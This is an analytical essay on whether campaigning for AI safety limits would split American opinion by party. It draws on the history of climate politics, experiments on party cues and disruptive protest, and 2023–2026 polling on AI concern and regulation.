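Democrats and Republicans were divided over climate change before its largest protests. By 2010, the gap between them on whether global warming had begun had reached 41 points. On 17 February 2013, about 35,000 people gathered in Washington for what was then the largest rally on global warming in American history. Norman's *Democrats Drive Rise in Concern About Global Warming* reported that 66% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans worried a great deal about the issue in March 2017. In 2018, Gallup observed that political polarization had grown again over the previous year. The school strikes inspired by the Swedish teenager Greta Thunberg began in August 2018, and the biggest took place in September 2019.

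Mass protest therefore cannot have started the split, though the strikes may have deepened it. The partisan gap on whether warming had begun grew from 34 points in 2016 to 54 in 2026, when only 6% of Republicans worried a great deal about it. But Donald Trump also spent much of that decade casting doubt on climate change and reversing climate policy, and national polls cannot separate his influence from the protesters'.

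The order of events also suggests that quiet campaigning would not have kept the issue out of party politics. McCright and Dunlap describe environmentalists as only moderately mobilized in the early 1990s, perhaps because they relaxed once Gore became vice president. The conservative countermovement still formed, provoked by the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where governments were negotiating environmental agreements, and by the prospect of international limits on industry. An AI treaty negotiated by officials could provoke the same reaction even without a mass movement.

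Later, when campaigning for the Waxman–Markey bill, national environmental organizations relied on partnerships with corporate leaders. Some accounts of the bill's failure blame the organizations for neglecting grassroots support. *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* (Egan and Mullin, 2023) describes how advocacy groups responded to the defeat by working more to mobilize people who were already concerned and less to persuade unconvinced politicians. So the party split partly caused the later mobilization.

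Critics of an AI movement can still object that a campaign can make an issue prominent without marches. Gore's film reached a mass audience, and the gap between the parties widened from 24 points in March 2007 to 34 a year later. Democrats accounted for most of that change, rising six points while Republicans fell four. A party leader can divide the public by publicizing an issue and persuading the party's own supporters, even if hardly anyone on the other side reacts against it.

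Keeping climate activism separate from other left-wing causes would probably have done less to avoid alienating conservatives than advocates of that approach hope. Egan and Mullin find that youth groups and environmental justice campaigners, who focus on pollution in poor and minority communities, have tied climate change more closely to civil rights. But by their account, this has happened since Waxman–Markey, when the parties' voters were already far apart.

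Climate politics also had features that AI may lack. Egan and Mullin note that Republican voters are concentrated in jobs and places that depend on carbon-intensive industries, which gave their politicians a local reason to resist climate policy. Frontier AI companies employ far fewer people, and no large region depends on them as West Virginia depended on coal. But strong rules on AI would also require more government intervention and an international treaty, and would impose costs on a rich industry, all of which made climate policy unattractive to conservatives.

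The party divide on climate change took more than a decade to spread from politicians to voters. There may be less time to make AI policy, and a party divide among politicians could block a law or a treaty well before it shows up in polls. Americans are also more used to taking sides by party than they were in 1997, so voters might follow politicians sooner on AI.

### What the split cost, and what one party achieved

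The Waxman–Markey bill failed partly because Democrats were divided. More than one in six House Democrats voted against it, many of them from places with heavy industry or coal, and it passed the House only with the help of a few Republicans. In the Senate, its supporters tried as hard to persuade doubtful Democrats as they did to persuade Republicans. Voters still had some influence. *Climate voting in the US Congress* (2015) reports that House members from districts more concerned about climate change were more likely to support cap-and-trade bills, even after accounting for party, ideology and campaign money.

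After 2010, climate policy depended mainly on who was president. Obama used executive powers to limit pollution from power plants and raise fuel standards for cars. Trump overturned many of those rules, Biden began to restore them on his first day in office, and Trump reversed course again after returning in 2025. American membership of the Paris climate agreement also changed with the president. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) argued that such swings made it important for Congress to put climate policy into law. Meanwhile, Republican-led states weakened clean energy programmes that Republican officials had once supported.

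The split also made Democrats more united and more willing to put political effort into the issue. In 2022 they passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which Egan and Mullin call the most consequential federal climate law to date. It relied largely on tax credits and other subsidies for clean energy, and left out the national emissions cap that had failed in 2010. No Republican in Congress voted for it. The Senate was evenly divided, so Democrats used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets some tax and spending laws pass with a simple majority, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke the tie. They needed the vote of Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who won concessions that environmental justice groups disliked.

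The Inflation Reduction Act shows that a cause with one committed party can achieve more than it did when that party was divided. But the act passed twelve years after Waxman–Markey failed, and it required Democrats to control the presidency and both houses of Congress. Twelve years would be a long wait for AI safety. Reconciliation, the budget procedure used to pass the act, is meant for taxes and spending, so it would suit subsidies for safety research much better than a ban on dangerous training runs.

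In July 2025, Republicans used the same procedure to repeal part of the law. No Democrat voted for the repeal, and a vice president again broke a tie in the Senate. Republicans ended the tax credits for electric cars that September and set early deadlines for new wind and solar projects. They kept credits for nuclear power and large batteries for longer, with new restrictions.

Egan and Mullin had hoped that clean energy would build its own support among Republicans. In 2021, four solidly Republican states, Iowa, Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas, had 38% of the country's clean power capacity, and Texas added more wind and solar power that year than any other state. Workers and companies there had an interest in keeping federal money, but this did not save the wind and solar credits. Limits on frontier AI would have even less support of this kind, because a rule against building something creates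 few jobs for the other party's voters to defend.

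## Does campaigning itself divide the public by party?

Polls on climate change show that the parties drifted apart, but not what would have happened if campaigners had behaved differently. Experiments come closer to showing this, because researchers randomly choose who hears that a party backs a policy or who reads about a road blockade. The results suggest that party leaders divide the public much more reliably than protesters do. Disruptive protest often turns people against the protesters, but in the main American experiments this happened regardless of people's politics.

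A campaign could still divide the public indirectly, by taking on other causes already associated with one party or by provoking opponents who then win over one party's leaders. The evidence on both is weaker because it comes mostly from case histories.

### Copying party leaders

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen tested whether people would follow their party against their own beliefs. He gave 48 strongly liberal and 31 strongly conservative students what looked like a newspaper report on a welfare plan. Some read about a plan more generous than any in the country, which paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child. Others read about an unusually harsh plan that paid $250. According to the report, 95% of one party's members in the House of Representatives supported the plan, compared with only 10% of the other's. The table shows the students' average support, from 1 (extremely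 opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| Plan and the party supporting it | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Harsh, Democrats in favour | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Harsh, Republicans in favour | 2.6 | 4.9 |

Liberals preferred a harsh welfare plan from Democrats to a generous one from Republicans, while conservatives preferred the generous Republican plan. They had noticed the difference between the plans. In another test, with 54 liberals, those who saw no party label rated the generous plan above the harsh one, by 4.75 to 3.31. When Democrats backed the harsh plan and Republicans the generous one, liberals rated the harsh plan higher, by 5.00 to 3.20. Students who knew more about welfare followed their party as closely as those who knew less. Most participants thought the plan's details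 and their own philosophy had shaped their opinion, and that the parties' positions had mattered little.

Typical voters would probably respond less strongly than Cohen's subjects. He chose students with firm party loyalties, described the parties as nearly unanimous, and quoted politicians' arguments as well as their positions. In a follow-up with 29 liberals, he left out the quotations, and learning that Democrats opposed the generous plan still lowered support from 5.20 to 4.07.

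Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used a broader sample and a real politician. Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on subjects such as the minimum wage, abortion and climate change, so they could truthfully attribute either to him. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,300 Americans (BYU News, *Does political party trump ideology?*). One group answered policy questions with no mention of Trump, another learned of his liberal statements, and a third learned of his conservative ones. Many people moved towards whichever position they heard was Trump's. Strong Republicans and self-described conservatives were among the most likely to move, even when the position was liberal. So were people who knew little about politics, which differs from Cohen's finding on knowledge. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* notes that Barber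 and Pope also found a weaker effect among Democrats for Barack Obama.

Parties also influence their voters' policy preferences outside experiments. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa studied two welfare reforms in Finland and found that voters' preferences shifted in response to measures their own party had initiated.

Party cues can also reduce support for an international agreement. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two survey experiments on an imaginary American trade deal. People supported it significantly less if they heard that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it. An AI treaty could therefore lose support among Republican voters because Democrats had endorsed it, even before any Republican leader had taken a position.

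Cohen expected party cues to matter less when people already understand a policy's merits and moral meaning, as with abortion. Few voters have settled opinions about how to license the training of an AI model, so politicians have more room to shape what voters think. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), Tappin and Mckay found that people relied less on party cues when they had clear information, but that urging them to think harder made no measurable difference. In a separate series of four experiments, partisans were on average less willing to follow their party after reading hints that special interests had influenced it. Opponents of the AI industry could use that finding, but the industry could also use it by pointing to the wealthy donors behind AI safety groups.

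There is less experimental evidence on AI itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered trial that ran from August to November 2026, randomly assigned people to think about AI's consequences through different parts of their identity, such as their economic position. Participants then divided $100 among four organisations working on AI's economic and social effects. The trial concerns the identities people bring to the subject, and a campaign may influence those identities through its choice of issues.

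### Taking on other causes

Many critics of a broad movement worry that alliances like those behind the October 2026 walkout would make AI risk look left-wing.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examined how AI policy became more partisan in state legislatures, using a survey of 129 state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022 and case studies of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. At first, neither party was closely associated with the subject, and many bills won support from both. Supporters of a bill could place it in a policy area where the parties were not already divided, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping". They could also rely on academics, whom both parties found credible, instead of civil rights groups or technology executives, whom one party might distrust.

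Jacobson and colleagues found that cooperation became harder as legislators connected AI to subjects that already divided the parties. This supports the advice to keep an AI campaign away from disputes over policing or race. But legislators also argued more once they moved from mild measures to stronger rules. A campaign that discussed only frontier AI would still be asking for strong rules, and could divide the parties for that reason alone.

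The study has weaknesses as evidence about a mass movement. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took the survey, and the case studies cover only bills that became law. The study also describes how politicians reacted to bills, and voters might react differently to a coalition of protesters.

### Provoking organised opposition

Surveys can't easily reproduce a rich and determined opponent, so evidence on counter-mobilisation comes mainly from history. In climate politics, industry and conservative groups organised well before the largest protests, and Republican leaders eventually took up their arguments. *From reflexivity to anti-reflexivity* gives the example of James Inhofe, the Republican chair of the Senate's environment committee, who in 2015 brought a snowball onto the Senate floor and called global warming a hoax.

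AI companies also began to fight regulation before a mass movement existed. In December 2025 Trump ordered the federal government to sue states that regulated AI and to withhold money from them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) describes the order as a victory for industry lobbyists over consumers, advocates and industry associations who had spent years pressing for state rules. The essay argues that the order clarified where each party's factions stood on AI.

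A larger movement could still strengthen the opposition, since companies have more reason to spend when they are more likely to lose. The movement could also give companies material for advertisements, especially if some activists break the law.

### Backlash against disruptive protest

For *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments on protests that people see as harmful or highly disruptive, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. According to Psyciencia, 3,399 people took part. Participants supported a movement less when its members used these tactics, whether the cause was animal rights, opposition to Trump or opposition to abortion. They saw the tactics as immoral, felt less connection with the protesters and so identified less with the movement. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the cause itself less.

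These effects depended little on people's ideology or their earlier views of the issue. Backlash of this kind would harm an AI campaign, but it would not divide the public by party. If 60% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans favoured a limit on frontier AI, and a blockade lowered support by ten points in both groups, the limit would lose its majority, but support would still be equal in both parties.

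Other researchers have found that people can dislike protesters without rejecting their demands. *Out of the labs and into the streets* describes an experiment in which a large sample of Americans read about either a legal climate march or civil disobedience. Reading about civil disobedience lowered support for the activists but did not change support for their demand to end new oil and gas drilling. It had only a small effect on donations to a climate group. People may also overestimate how much a protest changes their views. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of respondents appeared opposed to disruptive tactics, while 40% reported that the tactics had no effect on their support for climate efforts.

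Disruptive protesters can help more moderate groups. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people in total. In the climate experiment, participants read about a group called Climate Action Today. In one version, the group held peaceful marches and teach-ins. In another, its members damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group, Global Warming Warning.

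The violent tactics reduced support for Climate Action Today, but raised average support for the moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale. Willingness to sign the moderate group's petitions or attend its events rose from 48.9 to 53.1. These changes are small, since individual answers on support typically differed from the average by about 28 points. Participants saw the moderate group as more reasonable by comparison and identified with it more. The effect did not differ by party. Simpson and colleagues also varied the radical group's demands, from phasing out fossil fuels over 15 years to ending their use within a year, but this did not significantly change support for the moderate group. By analogy, a group that demands an immediate halt to frontier AI might not reduce support for one that wants safety tests, if both protest peacefully.

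The experiment made the two groups easy to tell apart. Participants read about them within minutes of each other, and nobody tried to convince them that both belonged to the same network. Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents who linked the groups in this way could weaken or even reverse the benefit. Leicht similarly objects that the public would not separate radical and moderate AI groups funded by the same donors.

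Evidence from Germany suggests that real media coverage can divide people politically even when an experiment does not. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight German outlets. Members of one group, Last Generation, blocked traffic, while another group, Fridays for Future, mostly held authorised demonstrations. When coverage of Last Generation rose over a 30-day period, comments about Fridays for Future became more favourable on left-leaning outlets and less favourable on right-leaning ones.

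That pattern did not last over longer periods. People who comment on news sites are also unlikely to represent the public, and the researchers could not assign the coverage at random. Still, the result suggests that an AI protest might affect supporters of the two parties differently once partisan media reported it.

### What the protests of the 1960s did to votes

The political scientist Omar Wasow studied how Black-led protests in the United States affected presidential elections between 1964 and 1972. He compared counties within 100 miles of a recent protest with similar counties that had none nearby. In counties that were at least 90% white, nonviolent protests raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 percentage points. Protests in which participants used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

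Counties near a protest may differ from others in ways that also affect voting, so Wasow also used rainfall to estimate the protests' effect. Rain keeps people off the streets and has nothing to do with how a county votes. In the week after Martin Luther King Jr. was assassinated in April 1968, rain made violent protests less likely in some places than others, almost at random. Using this variation, Wasow estimated that the violent protests lowered the Democratic vote in mostly white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 points. Rainfall earlier or later that month, when there were few protests, had no detectable link to the vote. Wasow then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without that April's violence, and the Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations.

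Protest also changed what Americans considered important. The share who named civil rights as the country's main problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, during a wave of nonviolent demonstrations. Newspaper coverage rose and fell with those demonstrations, and presidential campaigns do not explain the timing.

A peaceful movement can draw attention to its cause and win over people outside its own group. But the civil rights movement did so by moving votes towards one party. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, championed civil rights, while his Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, campaigned on "law and order". A movement can gain public support and still help tie its cause to a party if that party's leaders are the ones who take it up.

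The political scientist Ryan Enos, quoted in Daniela Blei's article about the research, warns against applying it directly to the present. In the period studied, racial tension was near its peak for the century, and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones. Americans also had fewer news sources, so a peaceful march could reach supporters of both parties through the same broadcast.

### Whether the messenger matters

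In Cohen's welfare experiment, people rated a policy more highly if it went against what they expected of the party supporting it, a result he had not predicted. With Republican backing, the generous plan averaged 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. With Democratic backing, the harsh plan averaged 4.59 and the generous one 3.88, though that difference could more easily be due to chance. Cohen suggests that people may trust politicians who argue against their usual bias, or may prefer moderates.

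In a survey experiment, Benegal and Scruggs (2018) varied the party of the speaker who corrected misinformation about climate change. Republican speakers, who were speaking against their party's usual interest, were the most successful at persuading people that scientists agree about climate change. The size of the effect depended on the listener's own party.

Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tested persuasion in a field experiment with 1,600 people. For a month, they advertised to Republicans in two competitive congressional districts, using online videos designed to appeal to conservatives. The campaign increased Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, caused by humans and harmful. The increase was several percentage points, which is good for one month of advertising but small beside the 54-point gap between the parties on whether warming has begun. The advertisements came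 after decades in which most Republican leaders had told their voters the opposite. An AI campaign that recruited conservative speakers early would have less opposing messaging to overcome.

The speaker's rank probably matters too. In a randomised experiment by Politico and the polling firm Public First, summarised in Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*, the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill that Trump endorsed. Endorsements from other Republican lawmakers had less effect. Trump's opponents, however, would give up about $33 a month in savings to resist a bill he endorsed. A single powerful endorser can therefore attract one party and drive the other away, so a campaign that wants to avoid a split needs leaders from both.

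Messages about AI can also appeal to people who do not know their source. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed voters quotations about AI without naming the speakers. Of these voters, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against working people. Only 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing civilisation has created. Toscano and Stone's organisation, the Institute for Family Studies, opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws. The poll did not measure how many Democrats would still agree with Hawley's statement after learning that it was his, which is what a campaign would most need to know.

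### A mass campaign that stayed out of party conflict

The American campaign against drunk driving won support from both parties. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter. The group built local chapters across the country, had bereaved parents speak to reporters and legislators, and pressed for tougher penalties. In 1984 Congress voted to withhold some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. President Ronald Reagan had at first objected that states should decide for themselves, but he signed the law.

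Several features of the campaign probably helped. Its best-known speakers were parents, not politicians or members of an existing political movement. They mainly blamed drivers who broke the law, so conservatives could treat the cause as a matter of crime and personal responsibility, while liberals could treat it as public health. The higher drinking age mostly affected young people, who vote less than older people, and no region's economy depended on drunk driving. Campaigners could also point to victims in every state and count the deaths each year. One success isn't enough to establish which of these features mattered most.

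AI campaigners can copy some of this. Toscano and Stone found that about 80% of voters want Congress to hold AI companies legally liable for harm to children, and parents whose children have been harmed by chatbots could speak to both parties. But of all the AI issues, harm to children is the furthest from an international agreement on frontier AI. Campaigners for such an agreement have no bereaved parents to speak for it, because the catastrophe they want to prevent has not happened, and the proposed limits would fall on some of the country's richest companies.

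### What short experiments leave out

Most of these experiments record how people feel a few minutes after reading an article. Mayrhofer and colleagues point out that laboratory studies, which often use invented groups, have tended to find that disruptive climate protest does harm, while studies of real groups have more often found no effect or a positive one. People may be annoyed when they first hear of a protest but then get used to it. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* reports that the early backlash against disruptive animal rights protests did not last.

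Experiments also hold constant the number of people who hear about a protest. James Ozden objects in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, a critique of Feinberg and colleagues' work, that a disruptive protest usually gets far more coverage than a peaceful one. Suppose that a march reaches one million people and persuades 2% of them, while a blockade reaches ten million and persuades 0.5%. The march gains 20,000 supporters and the blockade 50,000, although the march persuaded a larger share of its audience. But wider coverage helps disruptive groups only if the average viewer moves in their favour. If the blockade instead put off 0.5% of its audience, the cause would lose 50,000 supporters.

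*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, a study of British opinion, found that reading one article had a weak effect. Researchers can't simply multiply that effect by the number of articles people will read, because the effects might build up over the years, or each might fade before people read the next article. British attitudes to the environment moved away from the campaigners' views over the period, even though disruptive activism seemed to help more than it hurt.

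For AI, the largest gap in the evidence concerns politicians. Cohen, and Barber and Pope, showed what happens after leaders take a position, but a movement's effect on the parties depends on whether it causes leaders to take one. No experiment can test this by randomly assigning mass movements to countries. Early evidence from local government does not suggest that attention alone drives Republicans away. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), the share of Republican officials who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 43% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, while the Democratic share rose from 75% to 84%. The difference between the parties' increases was not statistically significant. *Go Mobilize* dates the first public protests about catastrophic AI risk to 2023, but they were too small to explain the change. Still, support for regulation grew among Republican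 officials while AI was getting much more attention and before either party's national leaders had made it a test of loyalty.

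## Is public opinion on AI risk dividing by party?

Public opinion on AI has begun to divide by party, though it is still much less divided than opinion on climate change. Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2023, but by 2026 Democrats were more worried and more likely to want strict rules. Most Republicans also want stricter rules, however, and voters do not clearly trust either party more on AI.

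### What the pollsters asked

The size of the gap between the parties depends on the question. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a March survey, found that 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were very or somewhat concerned about AI, a gap of 11 points. The gap in the share who were "very concerned" was 21 points. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no gap: about 85% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans saw AI as a risk to society. But those figures include everyone who called AI at least "somewhat" risky, and the parties have little room to differ when nearly everyone agrees.

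Poll results can also depend on whether people can answer "not sure". In May 2026, YouGov found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 2% thought it too slow. Those figures add up to 100%, so "not sure" was apparently not an option. In July, YouGov (2026) found 63%, 24% and 2%, and the other 11% probably chose an answer like "not sure". Among people who gave an opinion in July, 71% thought AI was moving too fast, the same as in May, so the apparent fall may not reflect a change in opinion.

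Party figures also come from small samples. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 646 Democrats and 519 Republicans in February and March. It found a 24-point gap between them on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, but sampling error alone could move that gap by about seven points either way.

The table below therefore groups the results by kind of question. The earliest results come from Pew surveys described in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). Several date from the weeks after 14 September 2026, when Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. They include *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). *Most adults think AI is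 developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll, and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers another October survey. The company ratings come from the Harris Poll, as reported by Axios.

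| Kind | Question | Poll | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop for Pew, 2021 | over 31% | 31% | Republicans higher |
| Worry | Same question | Anderson and Bishop for Pew, 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans +13 |
| Worry | Same question | Anderson and Bishop for Pew, June 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats +1 |
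| Worry | AI will affect the country negatively over ten years | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb–March 2026 | 35% | 47% | Democrats +12 |
| Worry | Very concerned about AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 28% | 49% | Democrats +21 |
| Worry | AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, 18–21 Sept 2026 | 29% | 53% | Democrats +24 |
| Worry | More anxious than hopeful | Navigator Research, Oct 2026 | 34% | 46% | Democrats +12 |
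| Pace | Too fast (apparently no "not sure") | YouGov, May 2026 | 68% | 77% | Democrats +9 |
| Pace | Too quickly (apparently with "not sure") | YouGov, July 2026 | 56% | 68% | Democrats +12 |
| Pace | Too fast | Labow for AP-NORC, 24–28 Sept 2026 | 54% | 76% | Democrats +22 |
| Rules | Government has regulated AI too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb–March 2026 | 53% | 77% | Democrats +24 |
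| Rules | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 59% | 88% | Democrats +29 |
| Rules | Put safety ahead of innovation | *Trump and AI*, 15–16 Sept 2026 | 73% | 80% | Democrats +7 |
| Rules | Want stricter regulation | International Business Times on Reuters/Ipsos, Oct 2026 | 61% | 80% | Democrats +19 |
| Rules | Want more regulation | Navigator Research, Oct 2026 | 61% | 74% | Democrats +13 |
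| Trust | Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | Anderson and Bishop for Pew, March 2025 | 54% | 36% | Republicans +18 |
| Trust | Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb–March 2026 | 8% | 73% | Democrats +65 |
| Trust | Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, 15–16 Sept 2026 | 40% | 4% | Republicans +36 |
| Companies | OpenAI's reputation score | Axios on Harris, 2024 | – | – | Republicans +1 |
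| Companies | OpenAI's reputation score | Axios on Harris, May 2026 | – | – | Republicans +12 |
| Companies | Anthropic's reputation score | Axios on Harris, May 2026 | – | – | 1 point |

The company figures are differences in a reputation score, not in percentages of people.

### Why Democrats became more worried

Overall concern about AI barely changed in Pew's surveys, but Democrats overtook Republicans as the more concerned party. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Between 2023 and 2025, the share fell by nine points among Republicans and rose by five among Democrats.

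Most of the change in concern about extinction has been among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Liberals and conservatives are not the same groups as Democrats and Republicans, but the pattern differs from climate change, where belief fell among Republicans as it rose among Democrats.

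The shift between the parties may have other causes besides party leaders. Pew found that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Younger voters lean towards the Democrats, so Axios suggests that part of the shift reflects young people's fears about entry-level jobs.

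Who is president may also matter. Republicans were the more worried party while Joe Biden was in office. Two months after Trump returned, they were much more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI. People may worry less about a technology when their own party oversees it. If so, a Democratic president could narrow or even reverse the gap without voters in either party changing their minds about the technology itself.

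### Rules and the current government

In each of these polls, most Republicans favoured stronger rules or thought the government had done too little. The gaps between the parties were widest, at 24 and 29 points, when pollsters asked whether the government was doing enough. To say no, Republicans had to criticise an administration they mostly support. When pollsters asked only what people wanted, the gap was between 7 and 19 points. So part of the gap probably reflects loyalty to Trump rather than opposition to rules.

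Some goals divide the parties much more than others. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise human control of AI and protecting workers. Democrats cared more about environmental harm, and Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with countries such as China (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

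The Reuters/Ipsos poll also found a wider gap between the parties on data centers than on regulation. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (蕃新聞, 2026), 69% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans supported limits on building data centers. That gap is 26 points, compared with 19 on regulation. An AI safety campaign that made these limits its main demand could therefore lose the majority support that regulation has among Republicans.

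The evidence that opinion is dividing by party is mixed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans opposed new data centers in their own area, a smaller gap than it found on regulation. Many conservatives who would not limit data centers nationally may still object to one nearby.

### Opinions of AI companies

Republicans have become friendlier than Democrats towards most large AI companies. A Harris survey found that the gap in how the two parties rate the reputations of Nvidia, Meta and X widened between 2024 and 2026. In the same survey, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said they had come to see AI more positively over the past year.

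Anthropic is an exception, with a gap of only one point. Earlier in 2026 it angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The dispute may have lost it the extra approval that Republicans give other AI companies. But companies with smaller party gaps generally scored higher for reputation, and Anthropic ranked 15th of the 100 companies rated, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

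Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year. They were still the most trusting group, but their trust fell the most. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, 56% of Republicans said they didn't know enough to say whether the people building AI represented their interests, compared with 42% of Democrats.

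### Which party voters trust on AI

Polls conflict on which party has the advantage on AI. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 51% of registered voters thought Democrats would handle AI better, while 46% chose Republicans. In September, a New York Times/Siena poll put Republicans ahead by 42% to 40% (Rothschild, 2026). Both leads were within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a "significant advantage" among likely voters, but its public summary does not give the size of the lead.

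The timing could explain some of the disagreement. The Times published its poll the day after Trump's hoax remark, so most or all of its interviews came before the remark, while Rasmussen's came after. But AP-NORC interviewed people later still and found the parties almost level, with 23% trusting Democrats more, 21% trusting Republicans more and 39% thinking neither party could do a good job.

The form of the question probably explains more. Almost all of Fox's respondents picked a party, while AP-NORC's could reject both. In a spring NBC News poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), 33% of voters called both parties inadequate on AI and another 24% saw little difference between them. When a poll asks people to choose, a small lead may reflect only which party they generally prefer.

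AI was the only issue on which Republicans led in the Times poll, while Democrats led by seven points on the economy. The Republican edge might therefore have come from voters who had turned against the party on other issues but did not yet connect AI with either side. Results on AI also varied by age, with Republicans leading by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailing by 32 among those under 30.

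Survey questions divide Democrats and Republicans far more when they name politicians than when they name parties or policies. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 73% of Democrats thought Harris would have done better than Trump on AI, and 68% of Republicans thought she would have done worse. Yet AI was the least divided of the eight subjects the survey asked about. On immigration, both figures were 85%.

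### Before and after Trump's hoax remark

Trump's remark was a clear party cue. The best test of its effect would be to ask similar samples the same question shortly before and after it. The table has no such pair of polls with figures for each party, so the comparison must use different questions and pollsters.

The survey of likely voters began the next day. Among Republicans, 73% put safety ahead of innovation, and 18% chose innovation. Although 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, 40% approved of his handling of AI and 42% were unsure. So most Republicans did not immediately adopt Trump's position, but many of them may not yet have heard about the remark.

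That survey's results sheet does not name a sponsor. Its layout resembles that of a results sheet from the AI Policy Institute (2026), a think tank that polls on AI, but this does not establish who paid for the survey. The sponsor matters because the survey asked people to choose between safety and innovation, and that wording suits advocates of regulation. Other pollsters found less Republican support when they asked about regulation directly.

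The later polls show no sign that Republicans turned against regulation. In February, 53% thought the government had done too little, and in March 59% did. In October, 61% wanted stricter rules in one poll and 61% wanted more regulation in another. A third of Republicans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 5 October, thought the administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough. Worry also appears steady, as 28% of Republicans were very concerned in March and 29% called the risks very serious a few days after the remark.

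Republicans may have become less likely to think AI is advancing too quickly. The share who thought so was 56% in July and 54% in late September, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the July poll apparently let people answer "not sure" and the September poll apparently did not. If the unsure share in July was the same in both parties, then among people with an opinion, about 63% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. In September the figures were 54% and 76%, so the share would have fallen nine points among Republicans and stayed the same among Democrats.

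The fall could also come from a difference between pollsters. YouGov uses volunteers who sign up to take surveys, while AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling. AP-NORC found that 8% of adults thought AI was moving too slowly, compared with YouGov's 2%. YouGov's figure for Republicans was 68% in May, so some of the decline may have happened before September.

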